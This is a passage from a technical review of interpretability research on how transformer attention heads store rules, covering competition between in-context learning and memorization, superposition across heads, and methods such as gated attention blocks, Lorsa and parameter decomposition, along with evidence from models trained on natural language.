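The strategies help each other in the second layer and compete in the first. A second layer partly trained for the skip-trigrams makes in-context learning much easier, but a first-layer head can't attend fully to both the previous token and the current one. In the last experiment, a one-layer model learned the skip-trigrams just as well, so the model doesn't need to go through in-context learning first.

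These experiments change the weights directly, so they are strong evidence about this model, but the effect depends on its architecture. In-context learning didn't appear in the two-layer model with rotary or sinusoidal position embeddings, and in one variant with feed-forward layers it faded and then came back.

Singh and colleagues then built a toy model of the competition. It consists of four vectors, a, b, c and d, which gradient descent adjusts to reduce

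(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + κ‖a⊗d‖²

The stars mark target values. The tensor product ⊗ means a mechanism works only when all three of its parts do. The variable a stands for attention to the previous token, d for the first layer's later role, and b and c for the second layer, which both strategies share. Multiplying the two errors lets either mechanism lower the loss. The constant μ leaves some loss even when the in-context mechanism is perfect, and the last term penalizes having a and d together.

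With μ and κ both set to 0.1, 20 numbers in each of a, b and c, and 160 in d, the in-context mechanism formed first and then faded as the slower one took over. This doesn't explain why fading happens in a transformer, because μ and κ build fading into the toy model. But the toy model also predicts that the faster mechanism stays if μ is zero. To make a similar change to the data, the researchers made the drawing in the context identical to the query, which makes the in-context comparison easier. In-context learning then persisted in the small model. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model, although without the change it had only partly faded by the end of training.

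They also tested whether the second-layer heads, which are small relative to the number of classes, store the rules in superposition. Heads that looked alike on average often attended differently on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention improved its predictions on its own but often made the whole model worse. The heads must therefore adjust to one another. This is consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it, as the dispute over conflicting skip-trigrams showed.

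### How data diversity selects a circuit

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (*Physical Review X*, 2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy varied how much a model had to store. They trained two-layer transformers with feed-forward layers on sequences from K Markov chains. Each chain has ten states and its own table of 100 transition probabilities. Every sequence comes from one chain, but the input doesn't identify which one.

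A model can predict the next state of a Markov chain in two ways. It can count what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, as an induction head does, which works even for chains the model has never seen. Or it can recognize the chain and use its stored transition probabilities. After 50 states, each state has appeared only about five times, so the counts give rough estimates. But if there are only 64 possible chains, six bits of information are enough to identify the right one.

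The circuit that recognizes a chain, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, computes an average over neighbouring pairs:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_(i−1), s_i)

The first layer turns each pair of states into a vector λ, and the second layer's attention averages these vectors almost uniformly to give φ. The last feed-forward layer predicts the next state from φ and the current state. Replacing φ with the average from a sequence generated by another chain made the model predict according to that other chain, so φ carries the model's information about which chain generated the sequence.

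All the models first learned to count how often each state occurs. What came next depended on the number of chains in training:

| Number of chains | Later course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The model memorizes the chains without forming an induction head |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | An induction head forms, and memorization later replaces it |
| Above about 7,000 | The induction head remains |

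The lower threshold depends on how fast the model memorizes the chains compared with how fast it forms an induction head. Memorizing more chains takes longer, but the time needed to form an induction head hardly changes. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of previous-token attention without changing the model's architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the last feed-forward layer the identity of the chain each sequence came from, the threshold rose tenfold. With 94 chains and 64 random seeds, some models formed an induction head early and others never did.

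The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a reduced model with only the parts needed to recognize chains, the number of chains the model could usefully store grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of φ, for dimensions below 100. Removing one hidden layer from the final network cut the number by a factor of ten. The estimate of 7,000 for the full transformer is an extrapolation from how long memorization took with fewer chains. A second method gave about 5,000, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

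So speed and capacity can both matter in the same model. This limits Nguyen and Reddy's conclusion that speed sets the threshold. They had already noted that this conclusion depends on the network's architecture.

### Which data favour the context?

The studies agree on several effects:

| Change in the data | Effect on in-context learning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More classes, items or chains to store | More likely to appear, and more likely to last in the chain task | Singh and colleagues; Nguyen and Reddy; Gibson and colleagues |
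| More predictions that stored pairs get wrong | Appears sooner | Musat and colleagues |
| More copies of the relevant pair in the context | Appears sooner | Musat and colleagues |
| Context example identical to the query | Lasts | Singh and colleagues |

Reddy also found that burstiness and a large number of items influence the balance between the two kinds of learning. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained 530 people and a set of transformers on the same kind of task, and both responded similarly to changes in the diversity and redundancy of the examples.

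In both studies, the induction head forms faster when more predictions depend on it, although the results for rare tokens appear to conflict. In the theory of Musat and colleagues, a larger share of rare tokens speeds up the induction head because those tokens are the ones that require the context. Bietti and colleagues found that it formed more slowly when the triggers were rare. Only triggers require the context in their Shakespeare task, so rarer triggers leave fewer predictions to learn from.

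The studies also disagree about which rule the model learns first. Bietti and colleagues and Musat and colleagues saw the stored rule first, but *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) says the opposite order is usual when a task allows both, which agrees with Singh and colleagues. The amount to memorize probably explains much of the difference. The Shakespeare task has 65 characters with one set of bigram statistics, while the drawing task has 12,800 classes. Singh and colleagues also found no in-context learning when they reduced the data to 1,600 classes with five drawings each, and suggested that the stored rule then formed too quickly. In the chain task, changing only the number of chains produced both outcomes in one type of model.

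It is less clear why in-context learning fades. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, in-context learning and memorization use largely separate parts, and fading required a stronger penalty on large weights in the attention head than in the feed-forward network. Once the network has memorized the labels, the head no longer reduces the loss enough to offset that penalty. Singh and colleagues instead attribute fading to competition for the first layer, with in-context learning giving way to a strategy that reaches a lower loss.

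The chain task fits neither account completely. Memorization replaces the induction head because it reaches a lower loss, but both circuits use the first layer to read the previous state, and only the second layer's role changes. In the drawing task, the first layer changed and the second stayed the same. A stored label depends only on the query's class, so that model no longer needs the previous token, whereas a model that has to recognize a chain still needs pairs of neighbouring states. Which parts two strategies can share seems to depend on the task, so a result about one layer in one of these models may not hold for the same layer in another.

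## Can the tasks test methods for taking attention layers apart?

Several methods divide an attention layer into simpler parts, each of which is supposed to do one thing. In a language model, nobody knows the right division, so researchers judge a method by how accurately its parts reproduce the layer and how easy the parts are to describe. In a task where researchers planted the rules themselves, they can also check whether the method finds those rules.

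The conflicting skip-trigrams showed that someone who plants five rules in the data knows what the model should predict, but not how it does so. If the model implements those rules with one head that predicts and another that cancels, a method that returns five parts has found the rules rather than the two-part mechanism. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to plant known parts in the model itself, not only rules in its data.

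### Five rules in two heads

Anthropic built a model of this kind in January 2024. It starts with five attention heads that serve as the true rules, each with a fixed OV matrix of random numbers, most of them zero. For every training example, the researchers fill the residual stream at several positions with random numbers and draw a random attention pattern for each head, also mostly zeros. The target is the sum of the five heads' outputs, with negative values set to zero (ReLU).

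The model has to reproduce this target with only two heads. It receives the five attention patterns and learns how to mix them into two, and it uses the same mixture for the five OV matrices. Let m_k be the two numbers that determine how much of rule k goes into each head. Multiplying everything out gives

output = ReLU(Σ_k Σ_l (m_k · m_l) A_k X O_l)

where X contains the vectors at all positions, A_k is the attention pattern of rule k and O_l is the OV matrix of rule l. The output is exactly right if m_k · m_k = 1 for every rule and m_k · m_l = 0 for every two different rules. But only two vectors can be perpendicular in two dimensions. The model can store two rules perfectly and drop the other three, or it can keep all five and accept some interference, which means that it collects information with one rule's attention pattern and processes it with another rule's OV matrix.

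Anthropic plotted the five pairs of numbers as points, which formed a regular arrangement strongly resembling those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The formula explains the resemblance, because the earlier model also had to make a table of dot products look like the identity matrix and then apply a ReLU. In that model, five rarely active features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. If the five vectors have length 1, the dot product is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs. Interference is therefore strong whenever it occurs, so storing all five rules is worthwhile only if interference seldom affects the output.

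This may be why the OV matrices had to be sparse. The researchers tended not to see superposition with dense matrices, and they didn't explain the difference. But a wrong matrix with few nonzero entries changes only a few numbers in the output, while a dense one changes all of them. The target for those few numbers is often zero, in which case the ReLU removes the error if it is negative.

The experiment is a compression exercise with no tokens, logits, queries or keys, and its mixing matrix contains ten numbers. The mixed attention patterns can contain negative weights, which a softmax never produces. The model also cannot discover something like the cancelling algorithm, because it can only recombine the five patterns it receives. The result shows that sharing heads can store rules efficiently, but not that a model trained on next-token prediction would share them. *Towards Understanding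 the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* calls the model a direct demonstration of attention superposition, but that description is fair only for this setup, which was built to allow little else.

These restrictions are an advantage for testing a method. The correct answer is five specific attention patterns with five specific OV matrices, so a researcher can apply the method to the two mixed heads and measure how close the result is to that answer.

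### Gated attention blocks

The researchers who replicated Anthropic's dataset of conflicting skip-trigrams were testing a method of their own, the gated attention block. It imitates a trained attention layer with a larger one in which heads have a reason not to share work:

1. Create a new attention layer with twice as many heads as the original.
2. Give each head a gate for every pair of destination and source positions. The gate is the dot product of two learned projections, one for each position, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Multiply the attention weight by it.
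3. Train the new layer to reproduce the original layer's output, and penalize it when several heads have their gates open for the same pair of positions.

If g_h is the gate of head h for a given pair, the penalty is

(Σ_h g_h^0.6)^(1/0.6)

The penalty is 1 for one fully open gate, 1.59 for two half-open gates, and 3.17 for two fully open ones, so it is lowest when a single head performs the task. The researchers also normalized the value and output weights so that training could not avoid the penalty by making the gates tiny and the weights large.

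They applied the method to their four-head model with five rules, where the rule for the token 4 had needed all four heads. In the gated layer with eight heads, each rule used a single head, and the model still predicted correctly after they removed any combination of the other heads. The method also worked on two other trained models and on models whose weights they had set by hand to store rules in overlapping combinations.

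The method found the planted rules, but not necessarily the mechanism. The gated layer only has to match the original layer's output. Because a gate can close completely, a head can add nothing when the token 0 is missing, without a second head to cancel its prediction. Five independent heads can therefore reproduce a layer's output equally well whether that layer used cancellation or overlapping combinations. The test on hand-set weights is stronger because the researchers knew the mechanism, but if a method gives the same answer for both mechanisms, we can't use it to determine which one a trained model uses.

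The penalty also applies only when several heads in one layer connect the same two positions. In Greenspan and Wynroe's task, the heads work together by attending to different signal tokens, so their gates don't conflict. The penalty doesn't apply to heads that work together across layers either.

A forum commenter described another gap, in which the penalty does not favor giving each rule its own heads. Suppose three rules each have to copy more information than one head can carry, so each needs two heads. They could share three heads, with heads 1 and 2 serving the first rule, 2 and 3 the second, and 3 and 1 the third, or they could use six heads, two for each rule. Either way, two gates are open whenever a rule applies, so the penalty is the same.

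### A penalty that keeps some rules together

Giving every skip-trigram its own head makes sense, but doing the same for every pair of tokens that an induction head can handle would hide the fact that it follows one general rule. Jermyn and colleagues wanted a method that separates independent rules and leaves an induction rule whole. Their attention replacement layer has many heads and learns to imitate one attention layer of a language model. For each head, they add a penalty of

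[‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖]^β, with 1/2 < β < 1

Here ‖ ‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A matrix that acts with strength 1 along N perpendicular directions has nuclear norm N.

Jermyn and colleagues state what the penalty favours without giving the arithmetic, which is short. Take N skip-trigrams with no tokens in common. Each needs one direction in the QK matrix and one in the OV matrix, all of strength 1. If each rule has its own head, every head costs (1 × 1)^β = 1, and the total is N. If a single head stores all of them, both norms are N and the cost is

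(N × N)^β = N^(2β)

Since β is greater than 1/2, the exponent is greater than 1, so one head costs more than N separate ones.

Suppose an induction rule's QK matrix uses N directions to match tokens and its OV matrix uses M directions to copy them. A single head that implements the rule has a penalty of (NM)^β. Matching uses the trace of the previous token, while copying uses the token itself, so any match can occur with any content. Splitting the rule into the simplest possible heads would therefore require one head for every combination of matching and copying directions, for a total penalty of NM. Because β is less than 1, this is larger than the penalty for the single head.

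| Rule to store | Cost of one head | Cost of the simplest heads | With N = M = 4 and β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N independent skip-trigrams | N^(2β) | N | 8 against 4, so they separate |
| Induction with N matching and M copying directions | (NM)^β | NM | 8 against 16, so it stays whole |

Splitting the induction rule only by what it matches doesn't lower the penalty either. Each of the N heads would then need all M copying directions, for a total penalty of N M^β, or 11.3 in the example. The two ways of storing skip-trigrams would have equal penalties at β = 1/2, and the two ways of storing induction would have equal penalties at β = 1, which is why β must lie between these values.

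The calculation leaves out competition for attention, which separate heads would remove. The two arrangements may therefore differ in accuracy as well as in the resources they need.

By the same arithmetic, the penalty would favor separate heads over the cancelling algorithm. For n rules that all begin with the token 0, each of the algorithm's two heads needs at least n directions in both matrices, so the total penalty is at least 2n^(2β). With five rules and β = 0.75, that is 22.4 if all directions have the same strength, compared with 5 for separate heads. So, like the gated block, the replacement layer would tend to find the rules but lose the original model's mechanism, returning one head per rule even if the original model had no such heads.

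In a language model, Jermyn and colleagues found replacement heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but they described the results as always "somewhat messy". They thought the training setup was the most likely cause. Layers with many heads were hard to train efficiently, there were many possible loss functions and settings, and no single number showed which version was better. In a layer with planted rules, the share of rules recovered could be that number. The team moved on to simpler methods, including multitoken transcoders, which build a feature's attention pattern from those of the original heads.

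### Low-rank sparse attention

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduces low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which also replaces an attention layer with one that has many more heads. Lorsa's heads are simple by design, rather than because of a penalty. Each head's OV circuit has only one dimension, so the head reads a single number from every source position and writes along a single direction. At each position, the layer keeps only the output of the most active heads.

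| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads per original layer | 12 | 32 |
| Heads per Lorsa layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Different QK circuits per Lorsa layer | 96 | 256 |

Lorsa found narrower versions of several known heads, including induction heads. One of the narrower induction heads specializes in the word "you" and draws almost equally on two of the original induction heads. In Llama, six heads respond to the prompt "36+62=", three for each number. For the 36, one detects a number from 27 to 43, another a number that ends in 4, 5 or 6, and the third a number that ends in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

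In an automated test, a language model described each head and then predicted its activity from the description. Lorsa did better than sparse autoencoders, an established method, in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. This suggests that the parts Lorsa finds are about as easy to describe as those sparse autoencoders find, but a part that is easy to describe isn't necessarily one the original model uses.

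The paper also counts the fewest original heads that together supply 90% of each Lorsa head in Pythia. About half the Lorsa heads needed only one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. The main text puts the share that needs several heads at about 25%, which doesn't match this breakdown from the appendix. Either figure supports the idea that attention rules are spread across heads but, as with the cancelling heads, neither shows that the model has too few heads.

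Using one dimension also affects what counts as a part. Lorsa has separate induction heads for "ve", for last names and for abbreviations, whereas the nuclear-norm penalty would favour a single head. On a task with a planted induction rule, the two methods would return different numbers of parts even if both worked ideally, so a researcher would have to decide in advance which number is correct.

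The QK circuits remain largely unseparated, because groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one. The imitation became much worse when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, or when there were fewer different QK circuits than original heads. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to explain where heads attend by adding up simple interactions, each between one direction in the queries and one in the keys. About a thousand of these interactions, mostly for induction, accounted for nearly all of the reconstructed attention patterns, which were still inaccurate.

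Lorsa has other limits. Most of its heads are inactive, and it treats one layer at a time. Early attempts failed to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers, as in an induction circuit. The version of the paper published at ICLR 2026 reports that replacing a whole toy transformer with sparse parts revealed clean circuits.

Researchers have begun using Lorsa to explain other models. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies it to a chess model. The replacement layers account for more than 60% of the variance in the original outputs, though Lorsa does less well in the middle layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* includes Lorsa heads in diagrams of how the language model Qwen3-1.7B reaches a prediction. These uses make it more important to know whether the parts Lorsa finds are real, and accuracy alone can't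 establish that.

### Recovering planted attention directions

Another approach is to look for rules directly in a head's QK matrix. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into perpendicular pairs of directions, and several researchers had assumed that these pairs match what the head responds to in destination and source tokens. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tested this assumption with planted pairs.

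Their toy model represents each token as a sum of features and has to reconstruct the features from that sum. Its attention head learns to attend whenever the destination token contains one feature of a planted pair and the source token contains the other. With 20 features in ten dimensions and one planted pair, the strongest pair of singular vectors aligned with the two planted features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 planted pairs, all 40 planted features matched singular vectors.

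The model helped to make this possible by moving the important features until they were perpendicular, which reduced its reconstruction error. The planted pairs also had different strengths, with target scores from 26 down to 7. If two pairs (u₁, v₁) and (u₂, v₂) have the same strength, the decomposition is not unique, because

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = u₊v₊ᵀ + u₋v₋ᵀ

where u₊ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and u₋ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, and likewise for v. The method could then return mixtures of the two rules. Skip-trigrams that occur equally often could cause exactly this problem. And since there are never more singular directions than dimensions in the head, the method can't list all the rules if a head stores more of them than that. Franco and colleagues kept the number of pairs within the head's capacity.

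### Dividing the original weights

Gated blocks, replacement layers and Lorsa all train a substitute, which may work differently from the original layer. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weight matrices into simple parts that add up to those matrices. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), each part is an outer product of two vectors. A learned function estimates how important each part is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. It also pushes as many importances as possible to zero.

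The method worked on networks that resemble Anthropic's January 2024 model but have no attention. It recovered parts that pointed almost exactly in the planted directions, both in a network that stores five features in two dimensions and in one that stores 40 features in ten.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to attention. A word's importance can depend on its position, as with the two uses of "bank" in "by the river bank, the bank manager", so they let the importance function compare tokens across the sequence. Their test model had two attention-only layers with one head each. Its input was a random sequence in which a special trigger token appeared in the middle and again at the end, and it had to predict the token that followed the first trigger.

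The decomposition found one part in each query and key matrix in both layers, and one in the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix had 11 parts, about five of them active at a time. The active parts traced the expected two-step induction circuit. Christensen and Smith think the second value matrix needs more parts because it has to convey which of 128 tokens to predict.

The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, but its first-layer attention differed noticeably. The KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. Since the loss covers only the final token, attention at most other positions may not matter. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that their evidence comes largely from removing parts, and that even a toy transformer's true mechanism is hard to establish.

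As in other tasks with a fixed trigger, the model doesn't have to learn general induction, so a single direction in the second layer's queries and keys is enough. This experiment therefore can't show whether the method would keep a general matching rule as one part or split it into one part per token.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* why removing all the unimportant parts at once is too weak a test. A method could pass it without revealing anything about the model, by creating a separate part for every text, chosen to reproduce the right output, and labeling all the others unimportant. The researchers therefore require the output to stay the same under every combination of removals among the unimportant parts, and train against combinations chosen to change it most.

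Because this stricter rule requires the parts to add up to the original weights, the cancellation between heads can't disappear as it can in a substitute layer. When the token 0 is missing, removing both heads leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so if a decomposition assigns the two heads to separate parts, both parts count as important. If a single part covers both heads, its weights contain the opposing contributions. Anthropic's skip-trigram task would therefore be useful for telling these methods apart, as long as researchers score the mechanism as well as the rules.

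Bushnaq and colleagues applied their version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Most of the parts in its attention layers extended over several heads. In the second layer, for example, one query part and one key part together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing the query part sharply reduced that attention. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that carry out more computations than the number of heads those computations are spread over, so parts that extend over several heads don't automatically qualify.

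The decomposition did not fully meet Bushnaq and colleagues' own standard. They searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts to remove. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so removing some combinations changed the output drastically. They argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since a search can exploit small, random interference between inactive parts, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

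## How much carries over to models trained on natural language?

Ordinary text has no planted rules, so researchers have to work out which rules a language model learned before they can compare it with one trained on a synthetic task. Several patterns from the synthetic tasks also appear in language models. One-layer attention-only models trained on text mostly copy with skip-trigrams, and some heads in a two-layer model specialize in brackets or set phrases. Researchers also used a synthetic task to correctly predict what heads in large models do when they have nothing to contribute. The match is weaker for claims about how rules are divided among heads, and the assumption that each head has a single function fails in at least one large model.

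### Copying in one-layer models

In the one-layer text models of Elhage and colleagues, most heads copy tokens. Their OV circuits raise the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and their QK circuits make the head attend mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next. As a skip-trigram, this is A … B → A.

A few heads handle a quirk of the tokenizer, which usually encodes "Ralph" as one token when a space precedes it but splits it into "R" and "alph" without the space. These heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". A one-layer model can do this, even though it resembles induction, because the link between the whole name and its pieces never changes, so the weights can store it.

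Elhage and colleagues counted copying heads using the eigenvalues of each OV table. An eigenvalue λ belongs to a combination of tokens that changes its own logits by a factor of λ, so a positive λ means these tokens make themselves more likely as a group. A random table would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads were copying significantly, and inspecting the tables by eye gave the same impression.

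The measure is not a strict test. Here is an OV table for two tokens:

| Source token | Effect on the logit of "a" | Effect on the logit of "b" |
|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | +4 |
| b | −2 | +5 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, both positive, yet attending to "a" makes "a" less likely. Eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, here −1 + 5 = 4, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this and found no definition of copying that fully satisfied them. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense instead of individual words.

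Copying avoids the conflict that Anthropic built into its skip-trigram task. A head that only copies never has to store OV-incoherent rules, because a copied token has the same out token whatever the destination. Conflicts occur in text, as the frequent skip-trigram "bugs" show, but a task made entirely of conflicting rules gives them more weight than they seem to have in these models.

### Repeated documents damage copying

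Text-trained models can also fail to learn this kind of copying. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly new text plus a small set of repeated documents. These documents recurred throughout training, whereas a repeated-subsequence task repeats tokens within one sequence. The repeated text did disproportionate damage. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, making up 10% of training, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one with half as many.

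Two one-layer attention-only models, one trained on new text and the other with 10% repeated data, were tested on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, where the name "Potters" splits into the tokens "Pot" and "ters". At the name's last three appearances, the model trained on new text gave "ters" a probability of over 97% after "Pot", while the model trained with repeated data gave it less than 4%. A one-layer model would normally get this right with a skip-trigram such as ters … Pot → ters.

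Hernandez and colleagues measured how well models of many sizes predicted 11 copies of one paragraph in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most harmful frequency, copying worsened as much as if the model had up to three times fewer parameters. The loss on ordinary text worsened only as much as if it had 1.15 times fewer. The copying test used just one paragraph, but a broader measure, the prefix-matching score, also worsened more than the loss on ordinary text did. This score measures attention typical of induction.

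A rough calculation by Hernandez and colleagues explains why a model might accept this. Suppose that the large model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, a model half its size has 2.2, and fully memorized text has 0. If memorizing the repeated 10% costs the large model half its effective size on everything else, its average loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is still slightly below 2.0. The incentive exists only when the repeated set is small enough to memorize and large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. This fits the observation that the damage peaked at intermediate numbers of repeats.

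In two-layer models, the damage was clearest where a name reappeared in an altered form. In "unDursleyish", the model trained on new text gave "ley" a probability of 68%, and the other model gave it 0.4%. Hernandez and colleagues wrote that a skip-trigram head seemed to have entirely replaced the induction head in one two-layer model. That would be a natural-language version of the competition between stored and in-context rules. But when they traced which earlier tokens contributed to each prediction, they found only weak signs that the induction head had become less active or that other heads were interfering with it. The replacement is therefore less certain than the loss of copying, which they measured.

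### Heads for brackets and set phrases

The synthetic tasks suggest that different heads should learn different rules. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* tested this in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. For each head, the researchers replaced the output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They then checked automatically whether each prediction fitted an induction pattern, a pair of brackets, a skip-trigram or longer skip pattern, or a run of adjacent tokens.

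Two of the 16 heads attended to the previous token, two performed induction and one attended to the current token. The other 11 mainly stored fixed patterns. Some were quite specialized:

| Head | Main speciality | Share of predictions that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer, 1:5 | Closing brackets, quotation marks and other delimiters | 98% |
| Second layer, 1:4 | Skip patterns, such as "prevent … from" and "accused … of" | 43.6% |
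| Second layer, 1:3 | Split constructions, such as "neither … nor" | 43.2% |
| First layer, 0:7 | Closing brackets, in a supporting role | 23.4% |

The 98% is convincing because the test for brackets required correct nesting. The 43.6% is harder to interpret. The researchers compiled their list of set phrases by looking at the same kind of predictions they later classified, so the list suited these heads, but it also missed many similar phrases.

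Closing a bracket resembles a skip-trigram in which "(" makes ")" more likely after almost any token, but the model must also track whether the bracket is still open. One head can do this for a single type of bracket by attending equally to every "(" and ")", if each "(" raises the logit of ")" and each ")" lowers it by the same amount. The head then raises the logit after "((a) b", which has two opening brackets and one closing bracket, and leaves it unchanged after "(a) b", where the two brackets cancel.

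The trained model doesn't seem to rely on this method alone. When the researchers disrupted only the information that 1:5 received from the first layer's pattern-storing heads, the model's predictions got worse for nested brackets but hardly changed for simple ones. Head 1:5 appears to be a skip-trigram head, but it depends on another layer, which no one-layer task could reveal.

Heads also changed roles during training. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient", but by step 50,000 it had switched to brackets. The prediction of "ago" after "years" moved from a first-layer head to a second-layer one. The model learned pairs of adjacent tokens first, then longer patterns and skip patterns, and induction last. In the Shakespeare task of Bietti and colleagues, the model also stored bigrams before it learned induction.

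### A prediction about idle heads

In many large models, some heads give most of their attention to the first token, even though it adds almost nothing to their output. Such a token is called an attention sink. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced the effect with a small synthetic task and then tested the resulting predictions in large models.

Each sequence in the task opens with a start marker. The characters after it follow the bigram statistics of Shakespeare's text, except after "t", "e" or a space, where the next character repeats the one before that trigger, so "at" is followed by another "a". In a model with one attention head and a feed-forward layer, the feed-forward layer predicted the bigrams and the head did the copying. When the current character was a trigger, the head attended to the character before the trigger. Otherwise, it attended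 to the start marker, whose contribution to the output was close to zero.

The marker gives the head somewhere to attend when it has no rule to apply, as Nanda had guessed it does in one-layer models. If the head attended to ordinary characters instead, it would raise their predicted probability and interfere with the bigram predictions.

Guo and colleagues found that the two sides of this arrangement strengthen each other. When the marker's contribution is small, more attention to it improves the bigram predictions, and more attention in turn pushes its contribution closer to a harmless constant. If the other scores are zero, the marker's score α grows with training time t roughly as

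α = ½ ln t

To raise the score by 1, training time has to increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The growth slows because the remaining error shrinks as the head's output gets smaller. Guo and colleagues also predicted that sinks would disappear if ReLU replaced softmax, because the attention weights could then all be zero, and this is what happened in the small model.

For large models, they examined Llama 2-7B and saved training checkpoints of OLMo-7B, two open language models with about seven billion parameters each. One head in Llama was active on computer code but attended to the sink on Wikipedia text. Removing it greatly increased the loss on code and barely changed the loss on Wikipedia. In OLMo, they compared four properties with the theory and the small models:

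| Property of the sink token | Theory | Small models | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score grows with the logarithm of training time | Yes | Yes | Inconclusive |
| Its contribution to the head's output shrinks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its vector in the residual stream grows steadily | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes |
| Almost all other tokens give it the same score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last property is good evidence because the researchers derived it from the small task and had not seen it reported for large models. But they followed OLMo's training with only one short prompt, and they chose the Llama head because it was easy to interpret. The residual-stream effect also appeared only with at least three layers. Unlike the uniform random sequences in this field's simplest experiments, the task keeps the character frequencies of English, so its success supports synthetic tasks that preserve some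 features of language more than it supports fully random ones.

### Features that draw on several heads

Evidence on whether heads share rules in large models comes from the multitoken transcoders that Jermyn and colleagues trained on an 18-layer language model. A multitoken transcoder imitates an attention layer with a large number of features, 100,000 in this case. A feature detects something at one position, moves it to other positions and writes it there along a fixed direction v:

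output at position i = v Σ_j (Σ_h m_h A^h_ij) a_j

Here a_j is how active the feature is at position j, and A^h is the attention pattern of original head h. The feature's own attention pattern is a mix of these patterns, with weights m_h that are fixed for each feature. If one m_h is large and the rest are zero, the feature relies on a single head.

Tying every feature to one head required more active features for the same accuracy. It also made the features harder to interpret, and more of them linked tokens that seemed unrelated. In a second experiment, the researchers described the values of heads in layers 4 and 10 with one shared set of features, which took about half as many active features as describing the layers separately. So attention features seem to extend across layers as well as heads, but one-layer tasks can show only how they extend across heads.

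In the synthetic work, a skip-trigram carries one dimension of information and an induction head carries many. Jermyn and colleagues also used the transcoders to test this distinction. Each transcoder feature carries one dimension, so an induction head should appear as a large group of features with nearly the same m_h, while skip-trigrams should form small groups. They did find groups of induction features. But when they grouped all the features by m_h, group sizes followed a smooth power law, with many small groups, fewer large ones and no gap between them. The distribution had the same shape whether they divided the features into few groups or many, and also when they used features from two layers.

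Jermyn and colleagues concluded that attention rules probably form a continuum, from broad copying to narrower kinds. Their sorting method may make the rules look more continuous than they are, because it compares only which heads a feature uses. Ten unrelated skip-trigrams that share the same heads would look like one ten-dimensional rule. Even so, the data contain no evidence that a language model separates skip-trigrams from induction as cleanly as researchers' tasks do.

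The 2025 update left the team more confident that attention superposition exists in models. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, are more cautious in *HeadVis*. They still suspect that some features extend over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real large language model and aren't sure that the toy models reproduce anything that happens in one. The two positions are compatible because the transcoders gave an average over many features, while a confirmed example would be one specific behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together.

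### Heads with several jobs

HeadVis is a tool for studying one attention head at a time on a broad sample of text. Luger and colleagues used it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and concluded that a head's behaviour on such a sample "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". Lin and Chanin have since made it available for 37 models with more than 36,000 heads in total (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026).

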